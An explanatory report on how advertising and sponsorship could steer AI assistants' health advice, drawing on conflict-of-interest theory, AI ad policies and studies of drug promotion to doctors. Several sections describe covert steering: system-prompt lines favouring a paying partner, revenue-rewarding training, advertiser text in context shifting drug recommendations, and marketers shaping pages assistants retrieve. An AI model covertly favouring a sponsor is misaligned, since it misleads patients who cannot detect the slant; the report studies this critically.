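# Commercial influence on health advice from AI assistants and the evidence from drug marketing

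## Conflicts of interest, drug promotion and AI assistants

AI assistants are products that use language models to answer questions in conversation. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them about health, and advertisers help fund some of these assistants. A patient with high blood pressure might ask an assistant which of two equally suitable drugs to request from her doctor, when the maker of one of them pays the company that runs the assistant. If the assistant recommends that maker's drug, she cannot tell whether the payment influenced the answer, because either drug would have been a good choice.

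Doctors have faced similar commercial influence for decades. Drug companies pay them fees, buy them lunch and send sales representatives to their offices, and many studies have measured what they prescribe afterwards. That research is the natural place to look for evidence of how sponsorship might affect an AI assistant. Sponsorship here means any payment or benefit to the assistant's maker or operator from a party that gains if people choose its product. A language model is very different from a doctor, though, so some findings about doctors may not apply to assistants.

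### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine's usual definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, adopted a close variant, with Thompson as a member. Its report, *Conflict of interest in medical research, education, and practice*, edited by Lo and Field (2009), defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or actions regarding a primary one. Referring to a risk rather than a tendency makes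 it clearer that a conflict can exist before any undue influence has occurred.

The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the health of patients, the integrity of research or the quality of teaching. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. The report's chapter on definitions, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, calls most of these secondary interests legitimate within limits. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, and the committee did not think it more corrupting than ambition.

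In the opening case, the primary interest is the patient's health and the secondary interest is the operator's income from the drug maker. The operator has the conflict, because the software earns nothing. Part of the definition fits the operator poorly. Doctors agree to put the patient first as a condition of their role, but the operator of a general-purpose assistant has usually made no such promise and may state that its product does not give medical advice. People disagree about whether the operator owes the patient anything like a doctor's duty, but the risk to her is the same either way.

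*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) argues that a conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation and not a judgment of their character. People accused of a conflict often reply that money would never sway them, but a doctor who takes a speaking fee and then prescribes impeccably still had a conflict. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and decision makers are not always aware of their own. The finances also matter because most patients cannot judge a prescription on its merits, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The National Academies committee adds that many clinical decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. The two blood pressure drugs are so evenly matched that inspecting the answer would not show whether money had influenced it.

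Several neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from this one:

- Bias is a systematic lean in judgment, and it needs no money. A doctor who trained on one drug may go on favouring it out of habit.
- An error can fall in any direction. A doctor misreads a kidney test and prescribes too high a dose.
- Fraud requires deliberate deception, as when a researcher invents patients to make a trial succeed.
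- Bribery is an exchange: a device maker pays a surgeon for each of its implants the surgeon uses.

American law has long treated the exchange as a separate matter. Lo and Field recount that in 1972 Congress banned payments in return for referring patients, or for ordering services covered by the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Thompson writes that when a gift actually distorts a doctor's judgment, the case goes beyond a conflict of interest and becomes a different offence, such as negligence or bribery.

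Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Thompson judges them by how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the size of the payment relative to normal income, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's freedom to decide. The harm depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent reviews the decisions. An assistant does badly on the last two because one commercial arrangement can affect every user who asks, and no colleague reviews each answer.

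### How drug companies promote their products

Patients normally cannot buy a prescription drug until a doctor prescribes it, so drug companies aim most of their promotion at doctors. *Conflicts of Interest and Medical Practice*, another chapter of the 2009 report, cites an estimate that the companies spent $57.5 billion on promotion in 2004, including $20.4 billion on sales visits, $15.9 billion on free samples and $2.0 billion on meetings.

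The trade's word for the sales visit is detailing. A representative comes to the office, often with food, talks about a particular drug and leaves samples. Representatives adjust the pitch to the doctor's personality and try to build something like a friendship. Companies also buy data on what individual doctors prescribe, which lets them choose whom to visit and check later whether the visits paid off. (That targeting makes life hard for researchers, because a doctor who already likes a drug may get more visits for that very reason.)

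Drug companies also hire doctors to persuade other doctors. In 2004 they sponsored about 237,000 meetings or talks featuring doctors, up from about 60,000 in 1998. Merck estimated internally that discussion groups led by a doctor produced almost twice the benefit in extra prescriptions of groups led by a sales representative. Speakers for one vaccine campaign received $4,500 for a 50-minute talk.

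In a national survey of more than 3,100 US physicians described in the same chapter, 94 per cent reported a relationship with industry in the preceding year. Most had received food at work (83 per cent) or samples (78 per cent), and 28 per cent had been paid for consulting, speaking or enrolling patients in trials. These figures predate the tighter code on gifts that the US industry association introduced at the start of 2009, so they reflect conditions at the time of the older prescribing studies better than conditions today.

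Direct-to-consumer advertising promotes prescription drugs to the public. The United States and New Zealand allow it, but most other countries do not. A commercial describes a condition, names a drug and tells viewers to ask their doctor about it. Because viewers need a prescription to buy the drug, the advertising works indirectly, by influencing what they ask their doctors for.

An AI assistant could carry drug promotion to either patients or doctors. A patient who arrives with a drug name from a chatbot resembles one who saw a commercial, and a doctor who looks up a treatment in a sponsored clinical assistant is somewhat like one listening to a drug company representative.

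### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The words it produces depend partly on its training and partly on the preceding text.

Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, from which it learns associations between drugs, diseases and reputations. If the web has more praise for one of the two blood pressure drugs, the model may lean towards that drug even if nobody has paid its operator. Developers then train the model further by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters or automatic checks prefer, which affects how cautious it is and how readily it names a product.

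A model's context is the text it works from when it writes a reply. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user does not normally see. An operator can use them to set a tone, to forbid diagnoses or, in principle, to favour a partner's products. Many assistants also search the web and add the pages they retrieve to the context, and these might include a recent guideline or a manufacturer's own site. The context also includes the conversation, which can now draw on users' health data. OpenAI has begun letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to its assistant (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The model receives all of this as one run of text. Developers train models to treat an operator's instruction differently from a sentence on a web page, but nothing built into the model guarantees that it will.

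An assistant's answers also vary by chance, so the same question can bring up one drug on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Steering, a change in an assistant's answer towards a product because of a commercial interest, could therefore raise how often the sponsor's drug appears from five times in ten to six, and no single patient could notice the difference.

A field experiment suggests that a slant in an assistant's advice can affect the care patients receive, though in this case no sponsor was behind the slant. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients at a large Chinese public hospital a chatbot to consult before their appointments, and studied more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Only 17 per cent of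 the patients with access used it, yet among all those with access, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87 per cent, and the share including a test rose by 2.7 points from 23 per cent. The shifts were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, and note that OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims. Avoiding lawsuits is also a secondary interest, so if they are right, an assistant's developer can have a conflict of interest even without advertisers. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the researchers did not vary the training. A careful doctor unconcerned about lawsuits might also warn people about antibiotics. The evidence is firmer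 that prescriptions moved in the direction of the advice, though the researchers could not tell whether patients ended up better or worse off.

### How many people ask

In May 2026, 29 per cent of US adults told KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, that they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent two years earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32 per cent had used AI for health information in the past year. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found that use had increased most among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older, an age group that takes a large share of prescription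 drugs.

OpenAI's worldwide count of people who discuss their health with ChatGPT has risen quickly. Chen and colleagues cite a company figure of about 230 million a week, and by July 2026 OpenAI was giving a figure of more than 300 million, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of US volunteers, 3.4 million of them from adults. Health was the main subject of 10.2 per cent, more than any other subject, and 49 per cent of the people had at least one conversation that touched on it. Volunteers who share their chats may not be typical, but the results are of the same order of magnitude as those of the surveys.

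Doctors also use these tools heavily. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of respondents had at least one AI application in their practice. The survey's headline figure of 81 per cent adds doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork, but 39 per cent used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024. Commercial bias in those summaries could affect treatment.

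OpenEvidence, a free assistant that answers clinicians' medical questions with citations, already earns its revenue from advertisements, often for drug and device companies. It reached about 65 per cent of US doctors in a single month, according to an NBC News report that Gizmodo relayed in *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the cited sources only when an answer surprised them. The 65 per cent may be higher than the medical association's 39 per cent because a count of users can include people who tried a tool once, while the association asked what doctors had made part of their practice.

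### The argument from doctors to assistants

The case for expecting trouble from sponsored assistants has four premises:

1. Industry payments and promotion change what doctors recommend.
2. The change is often worse for patients, or for whoever pays for the drugs.
3. Sponsorship can change an assistant's answers, through the causes that work on doctors or through others.
4. People act on the changed answers without correcting for them.

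If all four premises hold, sponsored assistants would distort care. Distortion here means steering that makes the advice worse for the patient, or for whoever pays, than it would be without the commercial interest. The second premise matters because steering alone may do no harm. If the two blood pressure drugs also cost the same, the patient loses nothing when the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug.

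The weakest point in the argument is the step from doctors to software. According to one common explanation, reported by Lo and Field, gifts influence doctors by automatically making them feel indebted. That explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which receives no gifts and owes no favours. But an operator who wants to promote a drug doesn't need the model to feel indebted, because a line in the system prompt might be enough. The third premise could therefore be true even if none of the psychology carries over, and experiments on the models can test it directly. If those experiments find no effect, the evidence on doctors' lunches could not save the argument. If they find a large effect, the studies of doctors would still help to show which products sponsors tend to push and what that costs.

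On the fourth premise, 69 per cent of those who use AI for health at least monthly told KFF they were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. That skill, if they have it, does not help when an answer names one of two good drugs, because the answer contains nothing false. Doctors are a limited check because they will often not know where a patient's request came from. In the American Medical Association survey, 29 per cent of physicians said no patient had told them about using AI.

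A further claim is that a safeguard from medicine carries over to AI assistants only if whatever made it work in medicine is still present. If a ban on gifts to doctors works by removing their sense of obligation, it can't work that way on a model, which has no such sense, and a ban on payments to the model's operator would have to work in some other way. Independent review may work better for assistants than it has for doctors, because a tester can ask an assistant the same question many times, with and without the sponsor's material, while nobody can rerun a consultation to see what a doctor would have prescribed without the free lunch.

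## How commercial money can reach an assistant's health answers

A drug maker that wants patients with high blood pressure to ask for its product could buy an advertisement below the assistant's answer. The advertisement cannot change that answer if it is not part of the model's input. The drug maker could also pay for web pages that the assistant is likely to retrieve, or pay the operator to work the drug's name into the answer. The operator could do this with a line in the system prompt, which can change thousands of answers without anything on the screen to show it.

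Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The notation do(π) means that someone has imposed a commercial intervention π, and do(∅) means that nobody has. If an assistant recommends the sponsor's drug five times in ten without the intervention and six times in ten with it, the influence is 0.1.

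Qiu and Mei sort interventions by who is behind them. An outside company may pay the platform, which they see as a matter for disclosure. A platform may favour its own products, which is a matter for antitrust enforcement. Outsiders may also manipulate what the model reads without the platform's cooperation, which is a security problem. For health advice, it helps to divide paid influence further by the point at which it enters the answer.

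| Route | Who pays | What the model receives | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement beside the answer | An advertiser pays the operator | The conversation, without the advertisement | A labelled advertisement |
| Advertisement in the context | An advertiser pays the operator | The conversation and the advertisement's text | A label, if the operator adds one |
| Instruction to favour a partner | The partner pays the operator | A line in the system prompt | Usually nothing |
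| Training or product tests that reward revenue | Advertisers or sellers, when users click or buy | Nothing unusual, because the preference is already in the model | Nothing in any single answer |
| The owner's own clinics, pharmacy or devices | Patients and insurers, who pay the owner's other businesses | An instruction, a catalogue or a booking tool | A shared brand name, where there is one |
| Marketing aimed at the pages assistants read | A seller pays writers or a marketing firm, and the operator gets nothing | A retrieved page, or text from training | A citation, if the assistant gives one |

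### Advertisements and instructions

ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes the sale as a relevance-weighted second-price auction. The auction considers both the advertiser's bid and how well the advertisement suits the conversation, and the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up. Advertisers pay per thousand views or per click, and OpenAI suggests a starting maximum of $3 to $5 a click. They can also supply "context hints" describing conversations where their product might be relevant. A maker of home blood pressure monitors could describe conversations about hypertension, but this would not guarantee that its advertisement appears in them.

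OpenAI also uses language models to choose and introduce advertisements in ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one model interprets the chat and proposes advertisements, an auction tool sets the placement and price, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to each advertisement. The model that answers the user runs on separate services and code. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, likewise describes a custom language model that uses several turns of conversation to infer what the user wants. The conversation therefore affects which advertisements are chosen, but according to OpenAI, the advertising system does not influence the answer.

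A user can still bring an advertisement into the answering model's context. By default ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements on the screen, but a user can share one with the model by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the advertisement's menu, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's responses about shared advertisements. Perhaps they cannot send the model further instructions, but it is now working from text that the advertiser wrote. In a test of 12 models reported by Shryock (2026) in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, a labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35 to 47.6 per cent. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, the exchange about the advertisement can also inform later chats.

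Researchers have also designed systems that deliberately place advertising in the model's context. The prompts in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) give the model a user's question and an advertiser's name and text. They instruct it to answer in exactly three sentences, mention the advertiser once, and connect the two "very naturally" instead of adding the advertisement at the end. A reader would have little reason to suspect a payment unless the operator added a label.

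As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctioned places inside the generated text. But in December 2025, Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI's early discussions covered advertisements "within or alongside" responses. When OpenAI launched ads, it placed them alongside responses.

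An operator can favour a partner without showing an advertisement. A pharmacy chain might pay the operator to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to mention the chain's shops first whenever someone asks where to fill a prescription. Many operators build assistants on models they license from another company, so the model's developer may receive none of the partner's money. Qiu and Mei describe no such deal for a health assistant, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because operators seldom publish their system prompts.

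### Influence that nobody sells as advertising

Developers can build a commercial preference into the model itself. If the rewards used in training depended partly on clicks or purchases, the model would learn whatever habits produced them. Ordinary product testing could have the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose a company tries two versions of an assistant, and one of them tends to end its answers about blood pressure by suggesting a home monitor. Users of that version click more often on the monitor advertisements below, revenue rises and the company keeps it. The model never received an advertisement or an instruction, and no single answer would look odd. (Buying a monitor may even be good advice.)

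OpenAI has committed itself against this. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises to optimise answers for what is most helpful, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and to put user trust ahead of revenue. These commitments concern decisions inside the company, so an outsider cannot check them by reading answers. Comparing answers to the same question with and without an advertisement would not expose a commercial preference either, because the preference would be present in both. Chen and colleagues attributed the antibiotic warnings to fear of lawsuits. If they are right, the warnings reflect a similar preference, for legal safety instead of revenue.

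A company that runs an assistant has a similar temptation to steer users to its other businesses. Amazon owns the primary care chain One Medical and an online pharmacy, so a health assistant it runs could send users to Amazon's doctors and then to its pharmacy. This arrangement fits the definition of sponsorship if the clinic counts as the party that gains and Amazon as the operator that benefits. But no advertiser has paid for the referral, so it would normally carry no advertising label, and users would have to know that Amazon owns these businesses to recognize its interest.

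Marketing aimed at the web pages assistants read falls outside the definition. In what marketers call generative engine optimisation, they write and arrange pages so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and repeat them. The seller pays a marketing firm and the assistant's operator gets nothing, so the operator has no conflict of interest and may well want to stop the practice. The answer can still shift towards the seller's product, so this is steering without sponsorship. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which sellers changed their market share by rewriting the product descriptions that AI shopping agents read.

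Many health searches now return AI summaries that draw on such pages. Jasmine Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, appeared in 92 per cent of searches about symptoms and 90 per cent of those about treatments.

An operator can keep marketing pages out by limiting the assistant to medical journals, but drug companies fund many of the trials that journals publish. Some material from drug makers, such as an accurate page on dosing, improves answers, and Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence sometimes helps users find what they need.

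### What OpenAI lets health advertisers buy

OpenAI at first barred advertisements from appearing near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It set this rule in its January 2026 principles and repeated it in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) when the US test began on 9 February. The advertisements went to logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan.

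The general exclusion lasted about two months. The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) records the main steps:

- In March 2026 OpenAI published its first full advertising policy.
- In April it stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice. Sensitive conversations stayed off limits.
- In July it clarified which health services could advertise and in which countries.
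- In September it clarified its right to decline advertisements that conflict with its principles, its business interests or its competitive position.
- In November it added detail to the existing rules on placement and on advertisers.

The September change means that OpenAI's own commercial interests can affect which advertisements appear, even if they have no effect on the answers.

Under the 20 November version, OpenAI may approve US health advertisers case by case in nine categories. These are disease awareness campaigns that avoid policy advocacy; dietary supplements; medical tests and diagnostic services; hospitals and urgent care; health insurance; dental services; vision services and products; minimally invasive cosmetic procedures; and consumer medical devices, wearables and apps. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare and medicine ads.

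Prescription drugs are not on the list, but OpenAI does not name them among its prohibited products either. They fall under its general restriction on regulated medical products, so the company could allow them by adding a tenth category. For now, the rule excludes the products studied in research on drug promotion but allows some with much weaker evidence behind them, such as dietary supplements, which US regulators do not check for effectiveness before they go on sale. OpenAI forbids unsupported treatment claims, so how much the weaker evidence matters depends on how strictly the company enforces that ban.

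OpenAI separately bars advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, and from conversations showing significant mental distress in a specific person. Its systems take into account the conversation's subject, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an advertisement. On its help page for users, OpenAI describes the ban more broadly, as covering "personal health", which a reader could easily take to mean any question about their own body.

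The difference matters to the patient with high blood pressure. If she asks which of two drugs has fewer side effects, she is asking a medical question that doesn't mention a patient, and since April such questions have not been off limits by default. If she adds that her own readings frighten her, she has disclosed something personal. The policy does not define a sensitive condition, so a person or an automated system has to decide whether a condition as common as hypertension is one. OpenAI uses automated systems, including language models, for most of its reviews, under human oversight, and acknowledges that no review system is perfect.

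Under the current list, neither of her two drugs could be advertised, but a blood pressure monitor, a supplement or a nearby hospital's heart clinic could be if the system classified her question as impersonal enough. Jasmine Pennic reported in November that the marketing company WebMD Ignite had begun running advertising campaigns on ChatGPT for US health systems, starting with cardiology at an academic medical centre.

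OpenAI promises that advertisers will not have access to chats and will receive only totals, such as views and clicks. But if a user has personalisation turned on, OpenAI's own system can use past chats and stored memories to help choose which advertisement to show.

### OpenEvidence and advertising to doctors

OpenEvidence, the free assistant for doctors, earns money from prescription drug advertising, which OpenAI's list leaves out. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search*, apparently from late 2025, cites an estimate by The Information that OpenEvidence's advertising brings in about $150 million a year. *OpenEvidence 推免費電子病歷整合服務 全美醫院皆可串接* (康, 2026) reports that a study published by the JAMA Network counted 355 monthly users in January 2024 and more than 703,000 in June 2026.

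Together those figures imply revenue of a little over $200 a year per monthly user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August 2026, with more than 1 billion people using the product each week. That is at most about a dollar per weekly user. The comparison is rough, because OpenEvidence's revenue estimate is older than its user count and many ChatGPT users see no advertisements. Even so, a gap of around two hundred to one suggests how much companies will pay to reach prescribers.

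OpenEvidence (2024) states that its information system and the system that displays advertisements are "fully unconnected systems", and that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to" influence content. It also promises to mark advertisements clearly.

The first of those claims is hard to take literally. EMARKETER says the advertisements appear alongside relevant content, and the policy provides for contextual advertising. To show an advertisement for a diabetes drug beside a question about diabetes, the advertising system has to receive the question's topic. Advertising can't influence the answer this way as long as nothing passes back from that system, which is presumably what OpenEvidence means.

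OpenEvidence's policy allows native advertisements, which resemble the material around them, and a click may lead to a sponsored content area on the company's own platform. Advertisers are responsible for the accuracy and objectivity of what they supply. OpenEvidence refuses advertisements for tobacco, alcohol, gambling and weapons, among other things, but not for prescription drugs. It can change the policy at any time by posting a new one.

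On 3 December 2026 the company made a much larger offer. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that hospitals nationwide can now connect OpenEvidence to their electronic health records for free. Pennic (2026) adds in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* that the offer works with any certified record system and has no licence or integration fee.

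With integration, an answer can draw on the patient's own record, such as several years of blood pressure readings, and on the hospital's treatment protocols. Six months after launch at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, more than 60 per cent of queries used information from the record. The University of Texas Medical Branch has had OpenEvidence inside its record system since March, according to UTMB (2026). As recently as 2025, OpenEvidence told users on its website that the US health privacy law did not cover their questions and that they should leave out protected patient information. The new offer includes the contract the law requires before an outside company handles such information.

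When hospitals pay no fee, OpenEvidence has to find the money elsewhere, and advertising is the obvious source. Fred Pennic does not report whether doctors will see advertisements inside the record, or whether the record could help select those advertisements. An advertisement matched to the patient a doctor is seeing would be better timed than a sales visit. Hospitals would do well to settle both points before they sign.

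### Where other companies stand

Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, competes for much of the same money. It sells marketing to drug companies and hospitals and gives doctors AI tools. Doximity and OpenEvidence reportedly resolved a legal dispute recently.

The general-purpose assistants differ more from one another. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

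- Google makes its existing search and shopping campaigns eligible to appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews.
- Microsoft puts advertisements below Copilot's answer and uses the whole conversation to trigger them. An "ad voice" introduces each one and explains its connection to the conversation.
- Meta may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise advertisements across its platforms. It does not disclose any paid placement inside the chat.
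- Perplexity shows product cards and lets US users buy through them, but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.
- Anthropic promises that Claude will stay free of advertisements, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include unsolicited product placements from third parties.

Google has treated its Gemini app differently from search. In January 2026 it said it had no current plans for advertisements in the app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. That statement is much weaker than Anthropic's promise because it covers only current plans.

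Microsoft's "ad voice" and the introductions in ChatGPT make advertising slightly harder to separate from advice. In both products, the operator adds text explaining an advertisement in the middle of a conversation, so users have to distinguish between two AI-generated or automated voices, only one of which is giving advice. Both companies rely on labels and position to help users do this.

Anthropic's promise covers conversations in Claude. Other businesses that work with a developer decide for themselves how to make money. OpenEvidence, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic, according to 康, and is funded by advertising. A patient or doctor who wants to know whether sponsors pay for an assistant therefore needs to check both the company that runs the product and the one that built the model.

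### The case for advertising

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for access. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in October, most of whom would lose something if the free plan shrank. Users who dislike advertisements can buy a more expensive subscription, or stay on the free plan without advertisements in exchange for fewer messages and features. OpenEvidence makes the same case for doctors, arguing that one in a small practice gets the same free tool as one at a wealthy hospital.

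OpenAI needs money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), a critical piece from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2024 called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling".

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that chooses how heavily to advertise to each type of user and a regulator that can cap that advertising. A tighter cap reduces the damage advertising does to the service, but it also leaves less money for quality. If quality were fixed, less advertising would improve users' experience. When quality depends on revenue, a moderate cap can be better than a strict one, as in the paper's numerical example.

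The example shows that strict limits can backfire, which is a serious concern for any proposed ban. It is less useful for judging health advice, where the worst harm may be one the user doesn't notice. A patient steered to an expensive drug could be entirely satisfied with the answer. Lawmakers have so far considered narrower limits. In 2026, US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

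The access argument also supports advertising in general better than it supports health advertising. OpenAI excluded health topics when it launched its advertising programme, and its examples of suitable advertisements were meal kits and grocery deliveries. It could presumably keep funding free access this way, though it would give up some revenue. OpenEvidence has less choice, because drug and device makers are the companies most willing to pay to reach doctors.

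### Two hard cases for the definition

Suppose one company sells the only treatment for an underdiagnosed heart condition. Its paid advertisement in an assistant lists the symptoms and suggests asking about a test, but names no drug. This is still sponsorship, because the company pays the operator and gains if people choose its product.

Yet the advertisement can have an influence without changing any answer, by prompting the user's next question. She asks whether the condition could be causing her tiredness, then what treats it, and an honest assistant names the only drug available. Anyone who asked the assistant the same questions with and without the advertisement would get the same answers. Qiu and Mei call influence over what the user does next "behavioural redirection", and they treat it separately from product mentions and the framing of an answer. It may lead someone with an overlooked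 illness to a diagnosis, but it may also send healthy people for tests they do not need.

This case could arise in practice, because disease awareness campaigns are among the nine categories that OpenAI may approve under its rules. A drug maker might still be refused, since OpenAI can turn away companies whose main business is in a restricted field such as healthcare. OpenAI also prohibits advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements, so a health department could not buy the same space to describe the same symptoms. A patient charity might be able to buy it. If the drug maker funded the charity's campaign, the charity would be the direct payer but would gain nothing from sales, so applying the definition properly means tracing the money to its source.

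A hospital may pay a software company for an assistant that refers patients to the hospital's clinics. This is literally sponsorship, because the company receives money from a hospital that gains when patients choose its services. But it looks harmless when someone opens the hospital's website and asks where to get a knee X-ray, because the hospital's name is at the top of the page and she probably wanted an appointment there anyway.

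She may next ask whether she needs a knee replacement, and then where to have it. The hospital earns money if she has the surgery there. If the assistant recommends surgery when physiotherapy would do as well, or leaves out a nearby centre with better results, the hospital's interest has distorted its advice and made it worse for her. She could see from the name at the top of the page whose assistant she was using, but not that another hospital would have been a better choice.

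## What payments and sales visits do to prescribing

The first premise of the argument from doctors to assistants is that industry payments and promotion change what doctors recommend. Dozens of studies have found that doctors who accept a company's money or meals prescribe more of its drugs. This does not show that the gifts change prescribing, because the same pattern would appear if companies gave mainly to doctors who already liked their products. The question became easier to study after August 2013, when a US law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, began requiring drug and device companies to record what they give each doctor. The government publishes the records in a database called Open Payments, and researchers can match them to prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the public drug insurance programme for older and disabled Americans.

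### Free meals and four brand-name drugs

Colette DeJong and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the new records to study meals. Their 2016 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* was the first to connect a single meal with a doctor's prescribing, according to UCSF's *With a Free Meal from Pharma, Doctors Are More Likely to Prescribe* (2016). They began with 279,669 doctors who had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions in 2013 in at least one of four common drug classes. In each class, they looked for doctors who had received meals promoting the most-prescribed brand-name drug. The payment records covered only August to December 2013, according to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs*.

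The companies made 63,524 payments to these doctors in connection with the four drugs. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

| Promoted drug | Competing drugs | Odds ratio, one meal against none | Prescribing rate, meals on four or more days against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (Crestor) | Other statins, for cholesterol | 1.18 | 1.8 times |
| Nebivolol (Bystolic) | Other beta-blockers, mostly for blood pressure | 1.70 | 5.4 times |
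| Olmesartan (Benicar) | ACE inhibitors and similar drugs for blood pressure | 1.52 | 4.5 times |
| Desvenlafaxine (Pristiq) | Other SSRI and SNRI antidepressants | 2.18 | 3.4 times |

The odds ratios come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*, and the rates for repeated meals come from a press release carried by AudiologyOnline. The odds are the number of prescriptions a doctor wrote for the promoted drug divided by the number for its competitors. An odds ratio of 1.18 means these odds were 18 per cent higher among doctors who had one meal than among doctors who had none, after adjustment for other differences.

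A large odds ratio can mean few extra prescriptions when a drug is rarely prescribed. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6 per cent of prescriptions in its class. An odds ratio of 2.18 would raise that share to about 1.3 per cent, or seven more prescriptions in every thousand.

Doctors who had more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates. DeJong and colleagues warned that these findings did not prove cause and effect, because the data came from a single period. The prescription data covered all of 2013 but the payment records covered only its last five months, so doctors must have written many of the prescriptions before the recorded meals. Doctors who took payments were also more likely to be men, work alone or practise in the South. Researchers can adjust for differences like these, but not for how much a doctor already liked a drug, because no database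 records it.

### What the reviews concluded

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, searched the literature up to September 2020 and found 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the company's drug, prescribed more brand-name drugs or had higher drug costs. Thirty studies found this in every analysis, and the other six had a mix of positive and null results.

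Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the findings "suggest a causal relationship" for two reasons. All nine studies that checked whether payments and prescribing were linked in time found that they were. All 25 that tested for a dose-response relationship found that larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing. But Mitchell and colleagues also rated 21 of the 36 studies as having a serious risk of bias and could not rule out that null results had gone unpublished.

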